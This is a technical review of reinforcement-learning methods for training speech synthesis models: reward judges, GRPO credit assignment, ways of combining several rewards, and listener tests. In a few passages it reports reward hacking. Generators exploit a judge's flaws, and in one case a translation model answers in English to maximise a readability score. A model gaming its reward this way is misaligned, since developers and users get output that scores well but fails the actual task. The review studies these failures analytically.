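| Fine-tuned model | 1.50 | 4.26 | 20.2 | 11.1 |
| DPO | 1.27 | 3.28 | 10.4 | 9.12 |
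| DiffRO | 1.09 | 2.57 | 8.38 | 6.35 |

The comparison favours DiffRO because its reward depended only on the words, while the DPO pairs also reflected speaker similarity. The paper reports no listening test.

A score based on codes may also fail to match what people hear. In another experiment, the team rewarded CosyVoice 2 for producing speech with a chosen quality rating. With a target of 2 out of 5, the judge's estimate from the codes fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but a separate quality predictor rated the final audio 3.77, almost the same as before. The renderer was trained on clean recordings and removed most of the noise specified by the codes. It also sets much of the speaker's identity, so the same problem affects age and gender.

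DiffRO needs every step of the judge to be differentiable, which rules out a generative judge that writes its analysis as ordinary text. It also passes the judge's flaws on to the generator very directly, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *RRPO* that generators can exploit those flaws. Large systems use DiffRO nonetheless, including *CosyVoice 3* (2025), which applies it with rewards for correct words, emotion and predicted MOS.

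### One score for 430 codes

Because GRPO gives every code in a reading the same advantage, it would reinforce a slurred "called" in reading 4 along with a sincere pause after "sorry". Slurred words should appear about equally often in good and bad readings, so their effects should mostly cancel, but only over many groups of readings. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) makes the same point about text, where a preference may depend on a few decisive words and dividing credit evenly among all the words dilutes the signal.

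For pronunciation, an answer key can locate the fault. *M5-TTS* generates eight readings of each text, transcribes them and aligns each transcript with the correct characters. At every character position j, it compares the number of errors, e, across the eight readings:

a_j = (mean errors at j − e) / standard deviation of errors at j

If only one of the eight readings gets a character wrong, that reading receives −2.65 at that position and each of the others receives 0.38. If all eight agree at a position, each receives zero there.

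A mispronunciation can begin with an earlier choice, so the method also passes negative values back to the preceding characters in the same clause. The value shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.72, with each character it moves back. In the paper's example, the values for a four-character clause change from 0, 0, −1 and 0 to −0.14, −0.37, −1 and 0.

The method then uses timestamps to map each character's value onto audio frames. A frame that lies entirely within one character takes that character's value, and a frame that straddles two takes a share of each. A skipped character has no audio, so its penalty goes to a nearby boundary or to the decision to stop speaking. The method multiplies these local values by 0.5 and adds them to a shared advantage for the whole reading, which is based on speaker similarity and pauses. All 16 codes in a frame receive the same total.

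After this training, the Chinese character error rate fell from 1.70 to 1.37 per cent and the English word error rate from 3.60 to 2.91 per cent. But *M5-TTS* reports results only for the complete recipe, so we can't tell from these figures whether local credit works better than one error score for the whole sentence.

Better-controlled evidence comes from language models that write database queries. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares two methods that calculate identical advantages and differ only in which parts of the output receive them. Directing each reward to the relevant parts raised average accuracy by 1.3 points in one comparison and 1.6 in another. It also made one model's responses 40 per cent shorter, because reasoning that did not affect the query received less credit.

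A naturalness judge has no list of wrong characters to show which tokens affected its score, but two papers on text use the judge's gradient to divide the score among tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates, for each token, how much the score would change if a blank replaced it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole output but gives more of it to tokens where the update should raise the score most. This puts it between GRPO and DiffRO, since the group comparison determines whether an output is reinforced and the judge's gradient determines which tokens get more of the advantage.

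Local credit assignment probably suits some prosody faults better than others. It can target a misplaced pause, which occurs at a specific point, but monotone delivery depends on how all the words in a sentence relate to each other, so no single frame causes it.

### Generators that start from noise

Some speech generators do not choose codes. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until speech remains. The probability of the finished waveform is too difficult to calculate, so the update has no log π(reading) to work with. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats each denoising step as a decision instead. The generator sees the current noisy version and produces a slightly cleaner one, and the reward arrives after the last step. Each step includes some fresh randomness, so the next version follows a bell curve with a known centre and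 width, and its probability has an exact formula. The update multiplies the final score by the sum of the gradients for all the steps:

score × Σ ∇ log p(next version | current version, prompt)

Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried this on WaveGrad 2R, a diffusion model trained on the single voice of LJSpeech. They used the MOS predicted by UTMOS as the reward and a second predictor, NISQA, as a check. They compared several ways of keeping the generator close to its original behaviour, including a KL penalty and their own method, which uses the diffusion model's original training loss. This loss measures how well the model predicts the noise to remove.

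| Training | UTMOS | NISQA | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5 |
| Score alone | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1 |
| Score and KL penalty (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1 |
| Score and original loss | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2 |
| Original loss alone | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4 |

Training on the judge's score alone lowered that score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the nature of audio, whose parts must fit together over time. But a version with a KL penalty raised the score, so the lack of any restraint may have mattered as much. The run in the last row used no reward, yet its UTMOS score rose by 0.26, about a third of the gain from the full method. Its NISQA score fell, however, which suggests that the judge's score did contribute to the full method's improvement.

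Flow-matching models, which include the renderers in the CosyVoice line, also turn noise into speech in steps, but each step is deterministic. The network predicts a direction, and the sampler moves a fixed distance along it. Different starting noise still gives different readings, but the steps have no probabilities for training to raise or lower.

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds randomness to the sampler. Each step becomes

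next version = m + s · ε

where m is a centre calculated from the network's prediction, s is the size of the noise and ε is a fresh random draw. A correction built into m compensates for the extra noise, so that in theory the sampler produces the same range of outputs as before. The log-probability of a step is then

log p = −(distance from m)² / (2s²) + constant

The update moves m towards the point the random draw reached if the reading scores well, and away from it if the reading scores badly.

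*FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to text-to-speech. Like *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which used it to clean up noisy recordings, it adds noise only to a few early steps and trains only on those. For CosyVoice 3's renderer, this meant two of the five to eight steps used in training. At a noise level of 0.1, the reward went up and down without lasting improvement, but at 0.5 it rose steadily. With too little noise, the readings in a group presumably differ too little for the scores to show which changes helped.

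Training part of a system with a reward can only change what that part controls. In CosyVoice 3, training the renderer on speaker similarity, recognition accuracy and predicted quality raised similarity on Chinese from 0.777 to 0.804, as measured by a network not used in training. The character error rate barely changed, from 1.20 to 1.26 per cent, because the planner had already determined the words. In F5-TTS, a flow-matching model that works directly from text, the same kind of training also lowered the error rate, from 1.81 to 1.55 per cent.

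Adding noise isn't the only solution. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without converting the sampler, which preserves the efficiency of deterministic steps.

### Reweighting what is already there

All these methods except DiffRO learn only from outputs that a generator has actually produced. The theory behind DPO shows what this means in the ideal case. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible generator is

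π(reading) ∝ π_ref(reading) · e^(reward / β)

Suppose a lively reading has a probability of 1 per cent, a flat one has 10 per cent, and the judge scores the lively one 0.3 higher. With β at 0.1, the odds shift towards the lively reading by a factor of e³, or about 20, so it goes from a tenth as likely as the flat one to about twice as likely. A reading with a probability of zero stays at zero, however high the judge would score it.

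Real training is a little less restricted. A generator builds readings from small pieces, so it can learn a good pause from one rollout and a good melody from another, then combine them. Over many updates, it can also reach readings that were extremely rare at the start.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* reports that GRPO raised a language model's success rate on a single attempt at competition mathematics problems from 14.3 to 23.4 per cent. The share of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts rose much less, from 50.2 to 53.4 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. In a separate test on open-ended prompts, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08.

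Some of that narrowing is avoidable. When the researchers multiplied the reward by a measure of how much each answer differed from the others in its group, the success rate in 128 attempts rose to 61.0 per cent, and the number of distinct answers on the open-ended prompts stayed at 5.49.

For speech, developers can check for this limit before training by generating several readings of each sentence and listening to the best one. If even that reading is flat, a better judge won't help much, and the generator first needs training on more expressive recordings.

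### The cost of each reading

GRPO needs new readings throughout training, and most judges can score a reading only after it has been turned into audio. *M5-TTS* uses 32 texts and eight readings of each, or 256 readings per batch. If each lasted two seconds, like the apology, a thousand batches would contain about 142 hours of speech. For each reading, the generator produces the codes frame by frame, a decoder turns them into sound, and a recogniser, an alignment model and a speaker network then process the result. To keep the hardware busy, *M5-TTS* generates and scores readings in parallel with training and accepts readings from a generator that is one update out of date.

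A generative judge that compared every pair within each group would have to write 896 analyses per batch. Training also takes more memory, because the generator, its frozen copy and the judge must all be available.

Offline DPO avoids most of this. Gao and colleagues had to render and score their samples only once, with five readings of each of about 10,000 texts, or some 50,000 in all. DiffRO avoids rendering altogether, but its judge never scores the final audio. Wang and colleagues still generate 512 readings per round for CosyVoice 3, but they train only added weights equal to 2.8 per cent of the renderer's size. *Flow-GRPO* saves time by using only ten denoising steps during training. The samples are worse than the finished model's output, but good enough for the judge to rank.

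## How are several scores combined into one reward?

GRPO ranks the readings in a group by a single number, but developers usually score several qualities of speech, such as the words, the voice and the delivery. When different readings score best on different qualities, the ranking depends on how developers combine the scores.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, Audio8-TTS uses

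fidelity = 0.7 · (1 − WER / 2) + 0.3 · (speaker similarity / 0.85)

where WER is a fraction and each bracket has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Cai and colleagues give WER more than twice the weight of speaker similarity, but they also divide WER by 2 and similarity by 0.85. As a result, a rise of 0.01 in WER lowers the reward by 0.0035, and so does a fall of 0.01 in similarity. One wrong word in the eight-word apology lowers the reward by 0.044, about as much as a drop of 0.12 in similarity.

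Shen and colleagues gave every score the same weight when they used their judge, GSRM, to train a spoken assistant. GSRM rates each reply on seven qualities of speech: expressive intensity, how well the expression suits the context, intonation, pacing, fillers and similar sounds, mispronunciation, and overall human-likeness. It also rates the complexity of the language. The reward is the plain average of these eight ratings. GSRM's ratings vary from run to run, so the team also averages repeated judgments of each reply. (The paper gives the number of repeats as both 20 and eight.)

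In the team's listening data, ratings of intonation and pacing correlated strongly with human-likeness, while ratings of fillers and mispronunciation correlated only weakly. Two of the paper's sample judgments show how a plain average can mislead. Listeners and GSRM both gave the conversation about the rescued puppy 2 out of 5 for human-likeness, yet GSRM's seven speech ratings for it (3, 4, 4, 5, 2, 3 and 2) average 3.29. Both gave another conversation a 3, but its speech ratings average only 2.86. The average reverses the listeners' order because the puppy conversation is rated one point higher on four narrow qualities and one point lower overall. GRPO would never compare these two conversations directly, but the same reversal could happen between two replies to one prompt.

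Annotators coded mispronunciation as 1 if they heard it, 2 if they did not, and 3 if they were unsure. Unless the team converted these codes before averaging, a reply earns more when the judge is unsure than when the pronunciation is right.

### Protecting the weakest score

A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Suppose a developer scores words and delivery from 0 to 1, and the generator produces three readings: a lively but garbled one (0.1 for words, 1 for delivery), an accurate but flat one (1 and 0.1), and a fair one (0.5 and 0.5). No choice of weights puts the fair reading first. With weights of 0.5 each, the fair reading scores 0.5 and the other two score 0.55. Moving weight from one quality to the other raises one of those two scores and leaves the fair reading at 0.5.

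A harmonic mean does put the fair reading first. With equal weights, it gives 0.5 to the fair reading and 0.18 to each of the others. When Shin and colleagues added speaker similarity to their call-centre reward, they used a weighted version:

R = 1 / (0.5/U_c + 0.3/U_ℓ + 0.2/U_s)

U_c is the utility for character error rate (CER), U_ℓ is the utility for the recogniser's likelihood, and U_s is (speaker similarity + 1) / 2. If any utility approaches zero, so does R.

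The harmonic mean also gives more influence to whichever utility is low. A small improvement in a utility raises R in proportion to that utility's weight divided by the square of its current value. If U_ℓ is 0.5 and U_c is 0.9, a small improvement in U_ℓ raises R about twice as much as an equal improvement in U_c, even though U_ℓ has the lower weight.

The run that used this formula was the one in which the error rate rose sharply, even though the formula's heavy penalty for errors should have protected accuracy. A heavy penalty therefore does not guarantee that training will avoid the failure.

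A gate is stricter. In their work on role-play, Ren and colleagues gave no reward at all to readings with too many errors:

R = 0 if CER is above 0.2

R = style score + 15 − 10 · CER otherwise

The style score is an average log-probability, typically about −4.7, so adding the constant 15 gives a reading without errors a reward of about 10.3. The gate depends on this constant, even though GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward. Without the constant, a good reading would score about −4.7 and an unintelligible one 0, so training would favour the unintelligible one.

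Below the threshold, each percentage point of CER reduces the reward by 0.1, which is a substantial difference in style score. In a separate test with 32 expert listeners, when two readings' style scores differed by more than 0.1, the reading with the higher score also got the higher human rating more than 80 per cent of the time.

The gate also affects what the generator learns first. Suppose seven of eight readings get a reward of about 10.2 and one fails the gate. The failed reading gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get about 0.38 each. A difference of 0.1 in style changes an advantage by only 0.03. While failures are common, training mostly teaches the generator to avoid them, and style has more influence as failures become rare.

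The experiment does not show whether the gate was necessary, because the comparison run that rewarded style alone dropped both the penalty and the gate.

### When one score drowns out another

The last stage of Audio8-TTS's training combines a fidelity score between 0 and 1 with a judge's score between −30 and 0. The table works through four invented readings of one sentence. The scaled columns show the result of applying GRPO's advantage formula to each score separately.

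| Reading | Fidelity | Judge | Raw sum | Scaled fidelity | Scaled judge | Scaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | −12 | −11.02 | 1.41 | −0.45 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.97 | −9 | −8.03 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −15 | −14.04 | −1.41 | −1.34 | −2.76 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −6 | −5.03 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The raw sum ranks the readings 4, 2, 1, 3, the same order as the judge's. Fidelity has almost no influence. If reading 4 had one of the apology's eight words wrong, it would lose 0.044 and still come first by almost three points.

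With separate scaling, the order is 4, 1, 2, 3. Reading 1 now ranks above reading 2 because it has the best fidelity in the group. A wrong word in reading 4 would now drop it to third place.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that this is a general problem with adding raw scores. For unrelated scores and a very large group,

correlation of a score with the advantage = (standard deviation of that score) / (standard deviation of the sum)

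If two unrelated scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so training optimizes the second score almost exclusively. Scaling the scores to the same standard deviation first gives them equal correlations with the advantage, 1/√K for K unrelated scores, or 0.71 for two. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 then has no more influence than one that scores from 1 to 5.

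The team first tested this in a simulation where a small network repeatedly chose among 50 options. Each of three rewards was the value of the chosen option plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first, so the two conflicted. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all from the raw sum, but learned all three when each was scaled separately. The simulation favours scaling, because the reward that varied most was also the least informative.

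Ichihara and colleagues then trained language models to translate English into easy Japanese. The rewards were BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a measure of how easy Japanese text is to read. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations with those of the starting model, considering both accuracy and readability.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against starting model (%) |
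|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| Raw sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| Raw sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| Separate scaling | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and training on their raw sum favored readability and reduced accuracy. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which earned 0.99 for readability.

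Separate scaling had the highest win rate for all three models tested on Japanese and both tested on Chinese. But the rewards do not fully explain these wins. With Qwen2.5-3B, separate scaling won 88.8 per cent of the Japanese comparisons, although neither reward had risen by more than 0.01. Either the translations improved in ways that the two rewards did not measure, or GPT-4o-mini's choices reflected something other than accuracy and readability.

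### Different results, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study of language models from NVIDIA, give another reason for separate scaling. Suppose a group has two outputs and each can pass two tests, worth one point each. In one group, the better output passes both tests and the other passes neither. In another group, the better output passes one test and the other again passes neither. GRPO on the total gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 in both groups, so passing two tests earns no more than passing one. (The figure would be 1 with the formula used for the four readings; GDPO calculates the standard deviation slightly differently.)

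GDPO scales each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A₁ is an output's advantage on the first reward alone, and w₁ is that reward's weight. With weights of 1, the output that passes both tests gets 1.41 and the one that passes a single test gets 0.71. GDPO then scales these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

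The paper states that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages in one example, but this is not true if the tests have equal weights. Of three outputs, the first two pass only test A and the third passes only test B. Their totals are equal, so ordinary GRPO gives them all zero advantage and the model learns nothing from them. With GDPO, the scaled scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for test A and the opposite for test B, so they add up to zero for each output. The advantages are non-zero only if the developer gives one test more weight.

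A learned judge gives continuous scores, so exact ties between totals are rare. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captions, extends the argument to continuous scores. It proves that, if the other outputs in a group are held fixed, GRPO on a raw sum gives an output the same advantage for every combination of scores with the same total. Scaling each score separately can give those combinations different advantages.

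This is a fault only if the original weights were wrong, since under the right weights two outputs with equal totals are equally good. Within any one group, separate scaling is also a weighted sum, with each score's weight divided by that score's standard deviation in the group. In the four-reading example, it makes 0.01 of fidelity count as much as 4.7 points from the judge, compared with 0.01 points under the raw sum. Experiments are needed to find out which rule trains a better model, since the proof shows only that they differ.

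In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, language models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching from ordinary GRPO to scaling the two rewards separately raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. With a model twice as large, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points.

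They also tried ordinary GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3 per cent, but correct formatting fell to zero. This may be because the reward for the right call ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. When all the outputs in a group make equally good calls, they differ only in format, and the division scales that small difference up to a full-sized update. Without the division, such groups have little effect compared with groups whose calls differ widely in quality. Dropping the division helped in the creative-writing experiment described earlier, but that model was trained with a single reward.

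Another experiment rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. The table gives percentages on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy: before | Raw sum | Separate scaling | Too long: before | Raw sum | Separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
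| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Every model gave shorter answers but lost some accuracy, and it lost less with separate scaling. The smallest model also did better with separate scaling on the other four mathematics tests. For the two larger models, the raw sum was slightly more accurate in four of the eight remaining comparisons, so separate scaling did not consistently improve accuracy. Separate scaling kept more answers within the limit in every comparison.

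A coding experiment with three rewards had a similar outcome. Models trained with the two rules wrote programs that passed about the same share of tests, but scaling each reward separately led to fewer overlong answers and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile.

### One reward at a time

Wang and colleagues compared ways of combining the three rewards that FlowTTS-GRPO used on CosyVoice 3's renderer: speaker similarity, recognition accuracy and predicted quality.

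One method picks a single reward at random for each prompt, instead of combining several, and uses only that reward to score the whole group of outputs. Differences in scale then do not matter, because each comparison involves a single kind of score. A developer can still favour a quality by making its reward more likely to be picked.

On average, this pushes the generator in the same direction as separate scaling. Suppose a developer uses fidelity for half the prompts and the judge for the other half. In the four-reading example, reading 1 would get an advantage of 1.41 from fidelity and −0.45 from the judge. The average is 0.48, half of its scaled sum of 0.97. But any single update may reinforce reading 1 or discourage it, so training is noisier.

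The alternative was a weighted sum:

R = similarity / s₁ + accuracy / s₂ + 0.4 · quality / s₃

Each s is the standard deviation of that reward across the current batch. With random choice, the scores swung early in training before rising. The weighted sum made them rise faster and more steadily, which fits the noise explanation.

In another run, the team did not divide by s. Predicted quality then rose quickly, while speaker similarity rose slowly. Ichihara and colleagues' theorem predicts this imbalance, because predicted quality varied more than speaker similarity. All these comparisons used 200 test sentences and the same automatic scores that served as rewards. Listeners did not compare the combining rules.

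### When the differences are trivial

Separate scaling has the opposite weakness to a raw sum, because it can give too much influence to a score that hardly varies. If the differences in fidelity in the four-reading example were ten times smaller, the fidelity scores would be 0.971, 0.970, 0.969 and 0.970. If every word is right, these correspond to speaker similarities between 0.762 and 0.768, a difference that listeners are unlikely to hear. But the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller, so the scaled values would still be 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0, and the ranking would still be 4, 1, 2, 3. Reading 1 would beat reading 2 because of a 0.001 difference in fidelity, although the judge scores it three points lower.

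Cai and colleagues give this risk as their reason for not scaling each score independently. Audio8-TTS sets a minimum on the standard deviation instead:

scaled score = (score − group average) / max(group standard deviation, minimum)

The minimum divisor is 0.005 for fidelity and 0.3 for the judge. In the shrunken example, the standard deviation of fidelity is 0.0007, so the formula divides by 0.005 instead and the scaled values become 0.2, 0, −0.2 and 0. The sums are −0.25, 0.45, −1.54 and 1.34, which restores the order 4, 2, 1, 3. In the original example, the standard deviation is 0.0071, above the minimum, so fidelity keeps its full influence.

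The minimum affects only the balance between the two scores. After adding the scores, Audio8-TTS divides by the standard deviation of the sums, as ordinary GRPO does, so groups of nearly equal readings still affect the generator as much as any other group.

FlowTTS-GRPO divides each score by its standard deviation across the whole batch, which has a similar effect to the minimum. If one group's readings have almost the same speaker similarity, the divisor still reflects larger differences elsewhere in the batch, so similarity has little influence on that group's ranking. The final GRPO step has the same limitation here.

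Adding the judge did not reduce Audio8-TTS's fidelity on average. Across nine languages, its mean error rate fell from 5.01 to 4.86 per cent in the last stage, and speaker similarity rose from 0.643 to 0.661. But Cai and colleagues do not compare this rule with another, so it is unclear whether the minimums contributed to these results.

### Weights that do not work, and weights that change

In the mathematics experiment, giving more weight to the quality a developer cares about more had little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight for correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight for length. The share of overlong AIME answers barely moved at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

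Their explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. The smallest model reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Training might likewise improve a speech generator mainly on qualities that are easy to improve, whatever their weights.

Rewarding short answers only when they were also correct worked better. With separate scaling, this gate raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above its level before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With a raw sum, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of answers were then too long. The gate also made the effects of changing the weights more predictable.

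That gate withholds the reward for the easier task until the model has done the harder one. Ren and colleagues instead withhold the style reward until the words are right, even though the words are probably the easier part for a modern speech generator. They put the words first because an expressive reading is of little use if nobody can understand it.

Weights can also change during training. Audio8-TTS automatically adjusts the weight of one term, a penalty on overlong readings. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, go much further in a system that answers medical questions. It has separate rewards for correctness, usefulness, expert guidelines, user feedback and format. Three factors adjust their weights:

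- Difficulty gives more weight to the qualities on which the model is still weak.
- Risk gives priority to safety.
- Redundancy reduces the weight of a reward that mostly repeats what others measure.

The redundancy factor addresses overlap between scores, which also occurs in speech. GSRM's plain average includes two ratings of expression and an overall rating that already depends partly on them, so expression counts more than once. A rule that detected this overlap could correct for it.

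Xu and colleagues also scale each reward with statistics that stay fixed during training, so a small difference stays small even when all the answers in a group become alike. However, medical answers are very different from speech, and reward weights that change make it harder to tell why a model improved or got worse.

A developer could instead learn the weights from listeners' ratings. If listeners rated each recording overall and on separate qualities, a statistical model could estimate how much each quality contributes to the overall rating. GSRM's human-likeness score is similar because the judge learned it from listeners' overall ratings. Using that score alone as the reward would avoid the reversal in the two sample conversations, but would lose the more specific information in the separate ratings.

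### How much is each quality worth?

Scaling puts scores in comparable units, but it doesn't determine how much each quality should count. Equal weighting is still a choice. In the four-reading example, it makes a typical difference in fidelity within the group count as much as a typical difference in the judge's score, whether or not the two differences are equally important.

Wang and colleagues gave predicted quality a weight of 0.4 because they considered speaker similarity critical for voice cloning. At 0.2, predicted quality stayed near its starting level. At 1.0, it rose faster, but speaker similarity improved more slowly. Someone building an audiobook voice, with no particular speaker to copy, could reasonably choose a different weight based on the same results.

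Listeners' priorities also depend on the situation and on the question they are asked. In Shin and colleagues' study, people who compared voices for natural pitch and flow chose the error-prone model trained with speaker similarity over the accurate but monotone one. A caller trying to write down an appointment time would probably prefer the monotone voice. Ren and colleagues told annotators to focus on style and how well the voice portrayed the character, and to ignore irrelevant differences in audio quality. Ratings collected this way can train a judge of style, but they cannot show how much audio quality a listener would give up for better style.

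These speech systems use the same weights for every sentence within a training stage. A generator that reads both telephone numbers and bedtime stories therefore learns a single compromise between accuracy and expression. Developers could instead set the weights by type of text, with a strict gate on errors for telephone numbers and more weight on delivery for stories. To choose the weights, they could play listeners pairs of readings, one with more accurate words and the other with better delivery, and ask which they would rather hear for that type of text.

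## Do people prefer the speech that results?

A rising reward shows only that the scoring models rate the speech more highly. Several teams have also tested their models with human listeners, who mostly preferred the trained model. But these tests are small, and few of them separate the judge's effect from the effects of other changes.

### Why the training score cannot show success

Training makes high-scoring readings more likely, whether they are good or the judge overrates them, so the score rises either way. In Ren and colleagues' role-play experiment, for example, training on the style score alone made listeners' ratings fall steeply.

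A simple calculation gives an idea of how much of a rise to believe. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality across readings of one sentence. If both follow bell curves, choosing a reading by its score gives

expected gain in quality = ρ × gain in score

with both gains in standard deviations. The top-scoring reading out of 100 typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score. With a ρ of 0.465, GSRM's correlation with listeners on unfamiliar conversations, its quality would be only about 1.2 standard deviations above average. With a ρ of zero, its score would be just as high and its quality no better than average. Even 0.465 may be optimistic here, because it comes from comparing different conversations, not readings of one sentence.

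Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B read each text 100 times, let a judge pick the best reading, and asked people to compare it with a random one. SpeechJudge-GRM's pick won 43.0 per cent of the comparisons and lost 30.2 per cent, with the rest tied. The Bradley–Terry judge's pick won 39.5 per cent and lost 32.5 per cent, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

That is a modest gain from 100 attempts. Either the readings differed little or the judges could not rank them well. The texts were also unusually difficult, including sentences that mix languages, so some wins may have come more from saying the words correctly than from better delivery.

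### A spoken assistant trained with GSRM

Shen and colleagues used GSRM to train a spoken assistant at Meta. Voice actors recorded 9,200 prompts, the assistant gave four replies to each, and GRPO reinforced the replies with the higher average ratings. Five people then compared the trained model's reply with the starting model's for each of 50 other prompts, which volunteers had recorded.

| Quality | Trained model preferred (%) | Starting model preferred (%) | Tie (%) |
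|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 82 | 12 | 6 |
| Tone | 74 | 18 | 8 |
| Intonation | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Pacing | 60 | 10 | 30 |

The trained model won on naturalness for 41 of the 50 prompts and lost on six. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few prompts the true win rate could be anywhere from about 69 to 90 per cent.

The 82 per cent is a share of prompts, not of individual ratings. For each prompt, the team removed outlying ratings and took the majority view, which makes a moderate preference look stronger. If each of five raters independently preferred the trained model 70 per cent of the time, the majority would prefer it on 84 per cent of prompts.

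It is also unclear how much of the win comes from the voice. The two models wrote their own replies, so the words differed as well as the sound. One of the eight ratings in the reward was for language complexity, and it favoured contractions, everyday vocabulary and short sentences. Raters chose which reply was more "natural / human-like", so a more conversational reply could win even if both voices sounded the same. Having both models speak the same text would have removed this doubt.

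Before giving an overall preference, the raters answered questions about pace, intonation and tone, which are close to the qualities that GSRM rates. This probably made them listen more carefully, but it also directed their attention to what the training had rewarded. None of the questions covered whether the replies were still correct or useful.

The trained assistant was compared only with the starting model. The result is good evidence that training with GSRM made the assistant sound more natural to these raters. It doesn't show that GSRM's written reasoning was necessary, because Shen and colleagues did not train a second assistant with one of the simpler judges.

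### Four ways to train one generator

Zhang and colleagues did compare training methods. They built a small text-to-speech model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-TTS, which had supplied none of the speech in their judge's training data. They then trained it with DPO in four separate runs:

- **Intelligibility pairs:** the pairs came from INTP, an existing collection that prefers the more intelligible reading.
- **Human labels:** the pairs and preferences came from the SpeechJudge annotators.
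- **Judge, offline:** SpeechJudge-GRM chose a new winner for each INTP pair before training.
- **Judge, online:** SpeechJudge-GRM labelled new pairs that the model generated during training.

Listeners checked whether each reading matched its text and compared its naturalness with that of the starting model's reading. The last column gives an automatic measurement averaged over five kinds of test material.

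| Training | Readings with correct text (%) | Naturalness gain (CMOS) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84 | 0 | 11.73 |
| Intelligibility pairs | 87 | 0.18 ± 0.07 | 9.19 |
| Human labels | 91 | 0.16 ± 0.08 | 9.55 |
| Judge, offline | 91 | 0.21 ± 0.12 | 8.51 |
| Judge, online | 90 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 8.85 |

All four runs improved naturalness, but not by much. Even the largest gain is a quarter of one step on the rating scale.

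The results are too uncertain to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that training with the judge improves naturalness more than the alternatives. The best and worst runs differ by 0.09, give or take about 0.12. Each system had 70 samples, each rated at least three times. By a rough calculation, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.09 would take about 250 samples per system. It might also have helped to have listeners compare the trained models directly with each other, since they compared each one only with the starting model.

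The run on intelligibility pairs used no naturalness labels, yet it gained about as much naturalness as the run on human preferences. The starting model misread the text in 16 per cent of its readings, and its WER was almost 24 per cent on sentences that mix languages. A reading with a garbled word also sounds less natural, so fewer mistakes could account for much of the gain in all four runs. This would fit the Korean call-centre result, where the model had few errors left to fix and training with a recogniser's reward made it sound worse. Comparing only sentences that both the starting and trained models read correctly would show how much of the improvement comes from better delivery.

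The listeners in this test were speech researchers with at least two years' experience in synthesis, whereas the judge had learned from the choices of hired annotators. This difference strengthens the test, because a gain that depended on the annotators' particular habits would have been less likely to appear with other listeners. But people who work on synthetic speech may hear faults that most of the public would miss, or forgive some that the public would not.

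The same listeners also compared how closely each voice matched its reference, and their answers did not follow the automatic score. Training on intelligibility pairs raised measured speaker similarity from 0.668 to 0.670, but listeners preferred the starting model's match by 32.9 per cent to 24.3. Online training with the judge lowered measured similarity to 0.661, but listeners preferred the trained model's match by 33.3 per cent to 25.0. Both preferences could be due to chance, and in interviews the listeners said they could hardly hear a difference. Changes of less than 0.01 in this score therefore do not seem to predict what people hear.

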